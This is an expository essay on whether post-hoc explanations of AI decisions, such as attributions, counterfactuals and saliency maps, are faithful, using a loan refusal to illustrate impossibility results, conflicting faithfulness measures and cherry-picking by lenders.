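# Explanations of AI Decisions: Whether They Are Faithful, and What Protection They Give

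## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and what it is for

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data, to score loan applications, read scans and pick cases for inspection. An explanation of one such decision describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model got from the facts of the case to its output. Software that produces these explanations is now routine. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those already using AI ran some explanation method on it. Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood the technology they had.

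Suppose a woman applies for a loan of £8,000. She earns £31,000 a year, owes £1,900 on a credit card, has moved house twice in three years and has 14 months of credit history. The lender runs her application through a neural network, which returns a score of 0.46. The cut-off is 0.50, so the lender refuses and gives "short credit history" as the only reason in its letter.

That wording is realistic. As of June 2024, the sample refusal notices in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* included "Limited credit experience". Lenders had to name factors they had actually used, but did not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

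The letter's sentence is supposed to be about the decision, so the fact that she has a short credit history is not enough to make it true. The network may have received the figure and barely used it. Or the figure may have lowered the score more than anything else did, and yet a longer history would still have left her below the cut-off. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, hold that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. "Short credit history" could correctly answer the first question but not the second.

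### From an application to a score

A neural network makes its decision through a long series of simple calculations. Software first turns each fact in the application into a number, say 0.1 for the short history, 0.4 for the income and 0.3 for the debt. These numbers go to a first layer of units, each of which multiplies every input by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The results become the inputs of the next layer, which does the same with different weights. This continues until the last unit produces a single number, which a formula converts to a score between 0 and 1. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It starts with random weights and, over many past loans, adjusts each one slightly in whichever direction brings the scores closer to the loans' actual outcomes.

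A single unit shows why the result is hard to summarize. Suppose its weights are 2 for history, −0.5 for income and −1 for debt, and its constant is 0.2. For our applicant the total is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the unit outputs zero. If her history rises to 0.3, the total becomes 0.3, and the unit outputs 0.3. For an otherwise identical applicant whose debt is 0.9, the same increase in history moves the total from −0.7 to −0.3, and the unit outputs zero both times. The effect of a longer history therefore depends on the rest of the application, and a real network has hundreds or millions of such units feeding one another.

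The lender could print every calculation its model made. A small network with 20 inputs and three layers of 200 units performs 84,200 multiplications per applicant, which would fill about 1,700 pages at 50 lines a page. The printout would be exact but useless to the applicant. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that such a trace always exists, and is even a formal proof that this input yields this output, but is seldom concise or illuminating.

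It is harder to say whether a short, illuminating explanation exists. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, tie understanding to compression. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody knows a similarly compact way to value a position in Go. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise objects in photographs to be more like Go, because most of what such a network stores is detail about a complicated world. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, in their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", that humans can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on cases they have not seen. A credit network with 20 inputs may well be easier to condense than one that recognises objects in photographs. Still, an explanation short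 enough to fit in a letter leaves out most of the arithmetic, and somebody has to decide what to keep.

### The forms an explanation takes

Most explanations come in one of five forms.

| Form | What it gives | What the applicant might read |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input contributed to this one output | Compared with the average applicant: history −0.13, debt −0.06, income +0.03 |
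| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would have changed the decision | With 26 months of history, and all else the same, you would have got the loan |
| Self-explanation | A language model's own account, in words, of why it gave its answer | I declined because 14 months is too short a record to judge |
| Concept-based explanation | Human ideas in place of raw inputs | "Unsettled finances" lowered your score |
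| Interpretable model | A rule simple enough for a person to follow directly | History 10 points, income 25, debt 20; total 55, pass mark 60 |

Attributions are the most common form of explanation in British finance. The Bank of England survey found that 72% of firms using AI ranked inputs by importance and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its inputs. Both are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them after the model's decision.

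Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals because a network's internal workings are hard to convey to a layperson. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. Ideally, a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would reverse the decision, though they add that describing several alternative changes may be more helpful, since people can alter only some facts. Our applicant can wait a year for her history to lengthen, but she cannot undo two house moves. A counterfactual also describes only the model, which may rely on irrelevant facts. If a lender's system favoured people born in January, it could be accurate to tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a January birthday.

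A lender can get a self-explanation only if it uses a language model, a network that produces text. Many language models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the answer, but how much the answer depends on that text is uncertain in each case. For concept-based explanations, *FACE* (2025), which presents a method for extracting concepts from a network, requires that the network actually use the highlighted concepts in its predictions. For example, "unsettled finances" may be a natural concept to the lender's staff but correspond to nothing in the network.

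Unlike the other explanations, the scorecard replaces the network. Its points determine the decision, so there is no separate explanation that could diverge from how the decision was made. This is true only while the rule stays readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that even simple linear models become hard to interpret when they have very many inputs, or inputs that rise and fall together.

### Faithful, or only convincing

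Researchers still use the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it seems to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it represents the reasoning process that led the model to its output.

Faithfulness and plausibility do not guarantee each other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates this with two extremes. A copy of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but plausible to nobody. Asking people which facts they would weigh, and presenting their answer as the model's, would produce an explanation that everyone finds convincing but that has nothing to do with the model. A human loan officer might well have said "short credit history", so the fact that it sounds right is no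 evidence that the network worked that way. An odd reason would also be hard to interpret. If the letter had given her phone contract as the reason, she could not have told whether the network really weighs phone contracts or the explanation method had failed.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on it.

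"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" concludes that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and not need the explanation. It also rejects testing whether people decide better with the explanation than without it, because a false explanation can still be useful. Suppose software highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and so make more accurate decisions, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

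Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Under a yes-or-no standard, one such input is enough to declare a method unfaithful, and critics have found one for method after method. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. The lender's method might be dependable for salaried applicants but poor for the self-employed.

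Recent work such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view, and it seems right about methods. It is less useful to the applicant, who has one letter about one decision and gains little from knowing a method's average. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for grading on single inputs, which she would need, but they left it to the field to build the scale. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests measure different proxies for it and their results vary across tasks and models.

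### Matching the outputs, or matching the steps

The term "reasoning process" is ambiguous. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and internally faithful if its steps match the steps inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call the internal kind "explanatory faithfulness", define it layer by layer. If an explanation implies values *sᵢ* at layer *i*, and the network computes values *xᵢ* there, the explanation is faithful to the extent that *sᵢ* is close to *xᵢ* at every layer, over a stated set of inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, doubt that layers are always the right unit, since one computation can spread across several. They instead require the explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild each component it describes, to within a tolerance *ε*.

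Two models can make the same predictions while reasoning differently. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which can put the same list into the same order by entirely different steps. They use it to argue against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind many existing tests, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

Suppose two lenders use different neural networks that agree on almost every applicant's score. The first network lowers the score directly for a short credit history. The second combines a short credit history, recent moves and a new phone contract into an internal signal that tracks recent immigration, and lowers the score based on that signal. Its inputs act as proxies, meaning that they stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. The explanation "short credit history" predicts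 both networks' scores about equally well, but it describes only how the first network works.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think an explanation of a system's behaviour is enough for the law. They argue that it need not trace the flow of bits, just as a person's explanation need not trace signals through neurons. It is enough that a simple rule gives the same prediction as the system for the case at hand and for small variations on it, which an outsider can check by changing the inputs and watching the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly holds that a faithful explanation of a language model's decision should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Researchers call this property simulatability. On this view, the letter is adequate if it lets the applicant predict correctly that 26 months of history will get her the loan.

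Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that there are far too many possible inputs to check them all. An account of behaviour alone must leave out some inputs or describe them only roughly, so it offers little assurance about unfamiliar cases. Doshi-Velez and colleagues themselves concede that a lender that never records a protected characteristic cannot test whether its system has built a proxy for it.

Internal faithfulness poses a separate difficulty because it presupposes that the network contains some reasoning, beyond its arithmetic, for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that it does from the networks' success. They argue that when a model predicts well on cases it has never seen, it would be a miracle if its internal quantities corresponded to nothing in the world. This argument is weaker for networks that have memorised answers or rely on bundles of crude shortcuts. Ayonrinde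 and Jaburi accept that such networks exist, and a credit model trained on one lender's customers could easily be one.

### What people want explanations for

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on who wants it. Suppose a fault in the lender's software drops joint accounts, so that people with ten years of borrowing history appear to have only 14 months.

A developer wants to find such faults, and an attribution that puts surprising weight on history for customers the bank has known for years would help find them. Lyu and colleagues cite a real case of the same type, in which models meant to judge whether one sentence follows from another did decently on the standard datasets when they saw only the second sentence. The datasets therefore contained clues that had nothing to do with the task. A convincing but unfaithful explanation would hide such faults from the people trying to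 fix them.

The loan officer who sees the score wants to know when to rely on it and when to overrule it. The punctuation example shows that an unfaithful explanation could in principle help with this decision, as long as it looks worse when the model is wrong.

Wachter and colleagues list three aims of an explanation for the person affected: to understand the decision, to find grounds to contest it, and to learn what to change for next time. These aims require an explanation that is true of that person's own case, at least about how the model behaves. If a joint account is missing from our applicant's file, a letter that accurately cites her "short" history lets her spot the mistake. If the letter wrongly cited her card debt instead, she would dispute the wrong figure.

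Another purpose of explanation is to reassure people that a system is safe and that its makers chose the data responsibly. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists this purpose in *What goes into an explanation?* alongside challenging a decision. Reassuring people is legitimate when the system deserves it, but an explanation only has to be plausible to reassure them, so it works just as well when the system does not. Here, reassurance value means how far an explanation raises trust or acceptance, as distinct from how far it helps people tell right decisions from wrong ones, and the two can conflict. In the experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who found a language model's reasoning trace helpful tended to conclude that its answer was correct, and the more convincing the explanations were, the worse users became at catching wrong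 answers. One of the formats tested was both helpful and protective, so the conflict is not inevitable.

### Three safeguards

An explanation requirement is a rule that an organisation must tell the person affected by a decision why it was made. A process requirement is a rule about how an organisation builds, tests, documents and monitors a system, regardless of what it tells people about individual decisions. Human review means that a person with authority to change the outcome checks the model's decision, before or after it takes effect.

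The boundaries are not always clear in practice. The ICO counts evidence of good governance as a "process-based" explanation. A letter describing how carefully the lender tested its network would therefore qualify, though under the definitions above it reports on a process, and it gives the applicant no reason for her refusal.

One reason to look beyond explanation is that a decision involves more than a model. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that explanations of the model often give regulators too little information about the rest of the process. It proposes keeping records at each stage so that outsiders can review both single decisions and the process as a whole. A point from Lillicrap and Kording's essay on neuroscience also applies here. A network's training code and objectives fit on a few pages that specialists understand, but its trained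 weights do not. A process requirement can deal with the code and objectives, which people can read.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that some discrimination shows up only in statistics about many decisions, as when a system approves more men than women with other factors held equal, but that these statistics cannot settle whether a particular refusal was wrong. The missing joint account would probably not be noticeable in an overall accuracy rate. A test on customers with joint accounts would catch it, if anyone thought to run one. A reviewer would have to check the accounts themselves to catch it, because the application on the screen shows 14 months.

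## What mathematics shows about scores for input features

In the attribution for the refused loan, the applicant's credit history scored −0.13, her card debt −0.06 and her income +0.03. Proofs about the methods that produce such scores apply to every model of a given kind, so they can establish what a reader may conclude from a score like −0.13.

### How two methods divide up a score

Game theorists devised the Shapley value to split a joint payoff among players. SHAP, the usual version for machine learning, treats the inputs as the players and the gap between an applicant's score and the average score as the payoff. It starts from an average applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how far each switch moves the score. These amounts can depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages them over all orders.

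Suppose a model has two inputs, history and debt, and an average score of 0.60. Switching history to the applicant's value lowers the score to 0.50, and then switching debt lowers it to 0.46. In the other order, switching debt lowers the score to 0.58, and then switching history lowers it to 0.46. History gets the average of its two changes, −0.10 and −0.12, which is −0.11. Debt gets the average of −0.04 and −0.02, which is −0.03.

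For a model with *p* inputs, the SHAP value of input *j* is

φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest take values from a reference population, called the baseline. S ∪ {j} is *S* with *j* added. The exclamation mark means a product of whole numbers (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which the members of *S*, and no other inputs, come before *j*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that an exact calculation needs 2ᵖ values of *v*. That is over a million for 20 inputs, so software usually uses a sample.

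Integrated Gradients, a method for models whose output changes smoothly, moves all the inputs together instead:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the applicant's list of inputs and *b* is a baseline case, such as an all-black image. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. The term ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the output changes with input *j* at each point on this line. The integral averages that rate along the line, and the first bracket multiplies the average by the change in input *j* from the baseline to the applicant.

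SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give the same inputs different scores. For a model that outputs *u* × *w*², with both inputs going from 0 to 1, SHAP gives each input ½, while Integrated Gradients gives *u* ⅓ and *w* ⅔. The mathematics does not determine which division is right.

They do share two properties, which are the basis of the argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The first is completeness, which means that the scores for all the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Integrated Gradients has this property only for sufficiently smooth models. The model's output for our applicant was 0.46, and her three scores add up to −0.16. If they cover all the inputs, the average output over the baseline must be 0.62.

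The second property is linearity. Some models add up a separate function of each input, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. A linear method gives each input of such a model the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties imply that input *j* must get a score of fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ. This score compares the applicant with other people, and doesn't show what would happen if her own value went up or down.

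### One score, opposite effects

Suppose a model's only input is income, which takes the values 20, 30, 40 and 50 (in thousands of pounds) equally often. A higher output is better for the applicant, and the cut-off is again 0.50.

| | Income 20 | Income 30 | Income 40 | Income 50 | Average | SHAP value at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
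| Model C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

Someone who earns 30 gets a SHAP value of +0.1 under both model A and model B. If her income rose to 40, model A's output would rise to 0.9, but model B's would fall to 0.2 and she would lose the loan. The +0.1 is correct in both cases, so she cannot tell from it which model she faces.

Model C matches A at 20, 30 and 40 and differs only for people who earn 50, yet its SHAP value at 30 is zero. A reader could easily take zero to mean that income made no difference, but changing income by 10 in either direction would move the score by 0.3 or more. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of this reading from a study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on overall survival.

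These models are odd, since few lenders would want one that lowers an applicant's chances after a pay rise. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently flexible class of models, such models exist for every applicant, every input and every pair of behaviours one might want to tell apart.

Their theorem needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. First, the input must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include some cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. One past applicant with a very different income is enough. They add that inputs that move in steps also work if there are more than a few steps. Second, the class of models must include every model that behaves in the specified way inside the neighbourhood and follows straight-line segments outside it. Moderately sized networks of the units described earlier, which replace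 negative totals with zero, meet this condition.

The proof generalises the example at income 50. However the model behaves near the applicant, changing the slope of a segment elsewhere changes the average output, and a suitable slope can give the attribution any value.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

Imagine an analyst who sees only the attribution and must decide whether more income would help or hurt. The analyst may use any rule, including one that involves chance. Bilodeau and colleagues grade the rule by two numbers. Its specificity is its lowest probability of a correct verdict over all models in which income helps, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models in which income hurts. A perfect rule would get 1 for both. Under the theorem,

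specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two numbers add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin achieves that, with 0.5 and 0.5, and so does always answering "helps", with 1 and 0. Models A and B show why nothing can do better. If the rule answers "helps" with probability *q* whenever it sees +0.1, it is right with probability *q* about A and 1 − *q* about B.

The same limit applies to two common uses of attributions. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower an input to get a better result. In the search for spurious features, someone checks whether an input that should not matter affects the result, as when a hospital asks whether a hidden watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. For very small changes, the plain gradient (the rate of change at the applicant's exact position) answers the second question perfectly, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients remain subject to the limit.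 But another year of credit history is a larger change, and over longer distances the gradient can mislead too.

These are worst-case grades, so a rule that was right about 99% of the models a lender might plausibly train would still fail if the class contained one pair like A and B. The theorem removes a guarantee but does not establish that most attributions mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training on real data might produce models with enough structure to make attributions useful, but they offer two pieces of evidence that it often does not. In a simple family of one-input curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of any complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. On eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment.

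The theorem does not apply to simple models. If a model is linear, so that each extra month of history adds the same amount to the score, attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. Outside knowledge can also help. If a lender builds a network whose score never falls as income rises, the direction of income's effect is already known, but this knowledge comes from the network's design and the attribution adds nothing to it.

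Another response is to give up one of the two properties, but researchers disagree about which. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness intuitive but too restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) faults linearity because it allows two models to have identical Shapley values even when the best order for adding inputs differs between them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores a language model's internal representations and weights. It has neither property because it compares its scores only with one another, so adding 5 to all of them would change nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to a method like this, but that alone is no evidence that the method works.

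### Asking the model directly

The most direct way to find out what a model would do with a different input is to change the input and run the model. To see whether 26 months of history would get our applicant the loan, the lender can enter 26, run the model once, and read the score, without computing any attributions.

Broader questions take more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output responds to an input at all within a range of width *δ*. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit *L* on how steeply the model's output can change, and count a response as significant if it reaches *ε*. Testing *n* random values in the range then never raises a false alarm, and it catches a significant response with probability

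1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of catching it. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

The limit on steepness is essential because without it, the model could have a narrow spike between any two values the auditor tried. The impossibility proof for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds for models that obey this limit. Direct testing also requires access to the model, which the lender has and a regulator can demand. An applicant who receives a letter doesn't have the model and usually has no way to run it.

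### When an explanation rules anything out

The impossibility theorem concerns one family of methods. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly what someone learns about a model from any explanation of a single decision.

Günther and colleagues represent everything the reader already knows as a class of possible models, such as "all decision trees". (A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a score, and its depth is the largest number of questions needed to reach one.) Learning the applicant's score rules out the models that would have given her a different score, and learning the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The researchers call the explanation informative if the models left after the second step are, as a class, less flexible than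 those left after the first.

Flexibility is measured here by Rademacher complexity, a standard tool. The calculation involves picking *n* random cases, labelling each one +1 or −1 by coin toss, finding the model in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels, and averaging that agreement over many repetitions. With outputs between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labels scores 1, and a class containing a single model scores 0. If an explanation leaves the score unchanged, the models consistent with it can still do practically anything on other inputs.

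Under this definition, an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still rule out nothing, as in "You got 0.46 because the model gave you 0.46." An explanation that someone invents without looking at the model also rules out nothing.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | A function with limited slopes that change slowly |
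| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| A rule that holds for most similar cases | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Some change that reverses the decision | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| The smallest change that reverses the decision | (informative for all of these classes) | |

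The SHAP result is the least obvious, since SHAP takes account of the whole population. It holds because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who match her exactly on at least one input. When inputs vary continuously, a random person almost never matches her exactly on any of them, so a deep enough tree can give the random test cases any scores without changing her SHAP values. Real loan data, however, contain inputs on which many people match, such as the number of house moves. Günther and colleagues state that many of their results hold under weaker assumptions than the ones they use, but this one may not carry over unchanged to a lender with mostly whole-number inputs.

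The last two rows of the table show two kinds of counterfactual. If 26 months is the smallest change that would reverse the refusal, then the applicant also knows that no smaller change would reverse it. This constrains the model across a whole region of inputs, however complex the model is. In practice, the software searches for a nearby change that works and does not prove that it is the smallest, so the applicant learns only that one particular hypothetical person would get the loan.

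This fact is uninformative on the strict definition, but it is also what the applicant most wants to know. If she waits a year, changes nothing else and the lender keeps the same model, she will get the loan. The definition matters if her circumstances change in other ways. She may reapply with 27 months of history and £200 more debt, and she cannot tell from the letter whether the model treats 27 months like 26. Günther and colleagues address the objection that an explanation need only account for one decision. They reply that single explanations are very hard to judge in isolation, and that the explanation methods themselves work by probing the model on other cases.

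They see two ways to make explanations informative. The developer can guarantee that the model is simple in a specified way, for instance that its slopes never exceed a given limit. Or the developer can guarantee that the explanation is locally stable, meaning that within a distance *r* of the applicant, explanations for any two people differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a matching result for counterfactuals, which are informative about continuous models only if they come with a similar stability guarantee. In both cases, the lender has to examine the model beyond the single decision before it can write the letter. Without this information, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

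The framework classifies an explanation only as informative or not, without measuring how much it conveys. A model can be quite complex and still be simple enough for its explanations to count as informative. Some accurate image classifiers, for example, have outputs that curve only gently. So the result does not show that explanations fail for every neural network, but whoever supplies an explanation is responsible for stating what kind of model it describes.

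The software can fail to explain even a simple model. SHAP's most common implementation, like several other methods, replaces random groups of inputs and measures how the output changes. According to *The Query Channel* (2026), such methods may be unable to recover a short, valid explanation even when one exists, because each replacement provides only limited information.

### Why measures of faithfulness conflict

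If no method comes with a general guarantee, a lender might still measure how faithful each explanation is and send the best one. Which one is best can depend on the measure, because the several measures in use can rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three of them. Below, s(x) is how strongly the model supports its decision, here the refusal, given the applicant's inputs *x*.

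**Infidelity** measures how poorly an attribution *φ* predicts the fall in support when the inputs are changed by some amount *I*. The predicted fall is φ·I, the sum of each input's score multiplied by its change, and the actual fall is s(x) − s(x − I). Infidelity is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over many changes, so lower values are better.

**Sufficiency** tests a short list *R* of the most important inputs by removing all other inputs and measuring how much the support for the decision drops, s(x) − s(only *R*). Lower is better, because the inputs in a good list should be enough to support the decision on their own.

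**Comprehensiveness** measures how much support for the decision disappears when only the listed inputs (*R*) are removed: s(x) − s(without *R*). Higher is better, because a decision should lose most of its support without its real reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model with four inputs, which we can call history, debt, income and moves. The support for refusal is 20. Removing one input at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They then compare three attributions, listing the two highest-scoring inputs from each.

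| Scores for history, debt, income, moves | Listed inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | History, debt | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Debt, income | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Income, moves | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first attribution has zero infidelity because it predicts exactly how removing any one input changes the model's support for the refusal. But the inputs interact, and history and debt alone support the refusal with a strength of only 1. "History, debt" is therefore a poor list by sufficiency, and "income, moves" is the best list by comprehensiveness, because removing those two leaves only history and debt. Adding an input never lowers the model's support for the refusal, so perverse behavior in the model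 can't explain the conflict between the measures.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an attribution does not specify what it claims, so the measures can disagree without two of them being wrong. A list of reasons could mean "the refusal depended on these" or "these were enough to produce the refusal", and either can be true without the other. Faithfulness requires the claim to match the model's behaviour, but someone first has to decide what the claim is, which alternative cases bear on it and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published measures differ in exactly these choices.

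The choice affects which reasons an applicant receives. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of a credit limit together add 4 points towards refusal, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, with 2 points for credit history and 2 for credit use, so a letter limited to two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it after reading the letter.

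Ranking inputs by how much changing each one alone would alter the result can miss inputs the model relies on. If a model imposes a penalty when *either* of two facts is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so this ranking gives neither fact any weight. The ranking still seems better for a letter meant to help someone correct errors, since a person usually disputes one entry at a time. A developer looking for everything the model relies on may reasonably prefer a method that divides the credit between the two facts.

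### Many correct explanations of one decision

When two inputs rise and fall together, such as income and credit card limit, two networks trained on the same loans can predict equally well while one relies more on income and the other more on the card limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of inputs can be faithful to each network, stable across networks and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Averaging over many networks gives a more stable ranking, but it may not be faithful to the one network the lender used to refuse a loan.

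With counterfactuals, the choice exists even for a single network. Our applicant might have got the loan with 26 months of history, £1,500 less debt, or a slightly higher income and one fewer house move. All three could be true, and which is "smallest" depends on how one weighs a month against a pound. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the provider of an explanation prefers one answer to another. In its example, a lender truthfully tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been recorded as male, and the lender should have given that explanation under its own preference for fewer changes.

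They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not first in the provider's own ranking of all the explanations its models and methods could produce. An explanation can be cherry-picked even if everything in the letter is true, so checking the letter against the model cannot show whether it was.

How much an outside auditor can verify depends on access. An auditor who has the full code, data, settings and ranking rule can rerun the procedure and confirm that it yields the reported explanations. An auditor who has only some of these can check for inconsistencies. If the auditor has only the explanations, as when rejected applicants pool their letters, Hinns and colleagues consider it infeasible to detect deliberate selection in nearly all realistic cases. They found that quality scores help little, because many methods search partly at random, and scores in their experiments often varied more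 between runs without deliberate selection than they changed as a result of it.

Even with full access, a successful rerun establishes only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, not that the provider disclosed everything it tried. Finding one better-ranked explanation is enough to expose a bad choice, but confirming that none exists may require searching an enormous number of candidates.

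Restricting the type of model makes the auditor's task easier. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear scorecard, but its letters together imply that an income above €50,000 helps women and hurts men. No linear scorecard can behave like that, so the auditor can tell without seeing the model that the lender's account is wrong or incomplete. With a large neural network, almost any collection of letters is possible.

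Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the choices before anyone sees the results. In a field like banking, shared standards would specify the ranking rule, which changes count as feasible, which types of model are permitted and how counterfactuals are generated. If a method involves chance, the provider would declare its random starting points in advance. Without these process requirements, an explanation requirement in this setting gives an applicant little protection from a lender that would rather not tell her the real reason.

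## Tests of explanation methods on models with known faults

The impossibility theorem does not show how often explanations mislead about the networks people train in practice. To measure this, researchers need to know the true reasons for a network's decisions. They usually don't, so they build models whose reasons they control. For instance, they could edit a lender's loan records so that everyone with a certain phone contract defaulted, train a network on the edited records, and confirm that changing the contract changes the score. They would then check whether the phone contract appears in the explanation of a refusal.

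Most of these experiments use images, so a feature attribution gives every pixel a score, and the scores are shown as a heat map, or saliency map. In the earliest tests, researchers checked only whether the map depended on the network, without planting any fault.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a network should at least change when the network changes drastically. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, until no learned weights were left. They redrew the saliency maps after each step.

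Scrambling the network's layers changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, a method that scores whole regions of the image using one of the network's late layers. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same maps however many layers the researchers scrambled. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of scrambling, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change. But the correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost at once when the calculation kept track of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

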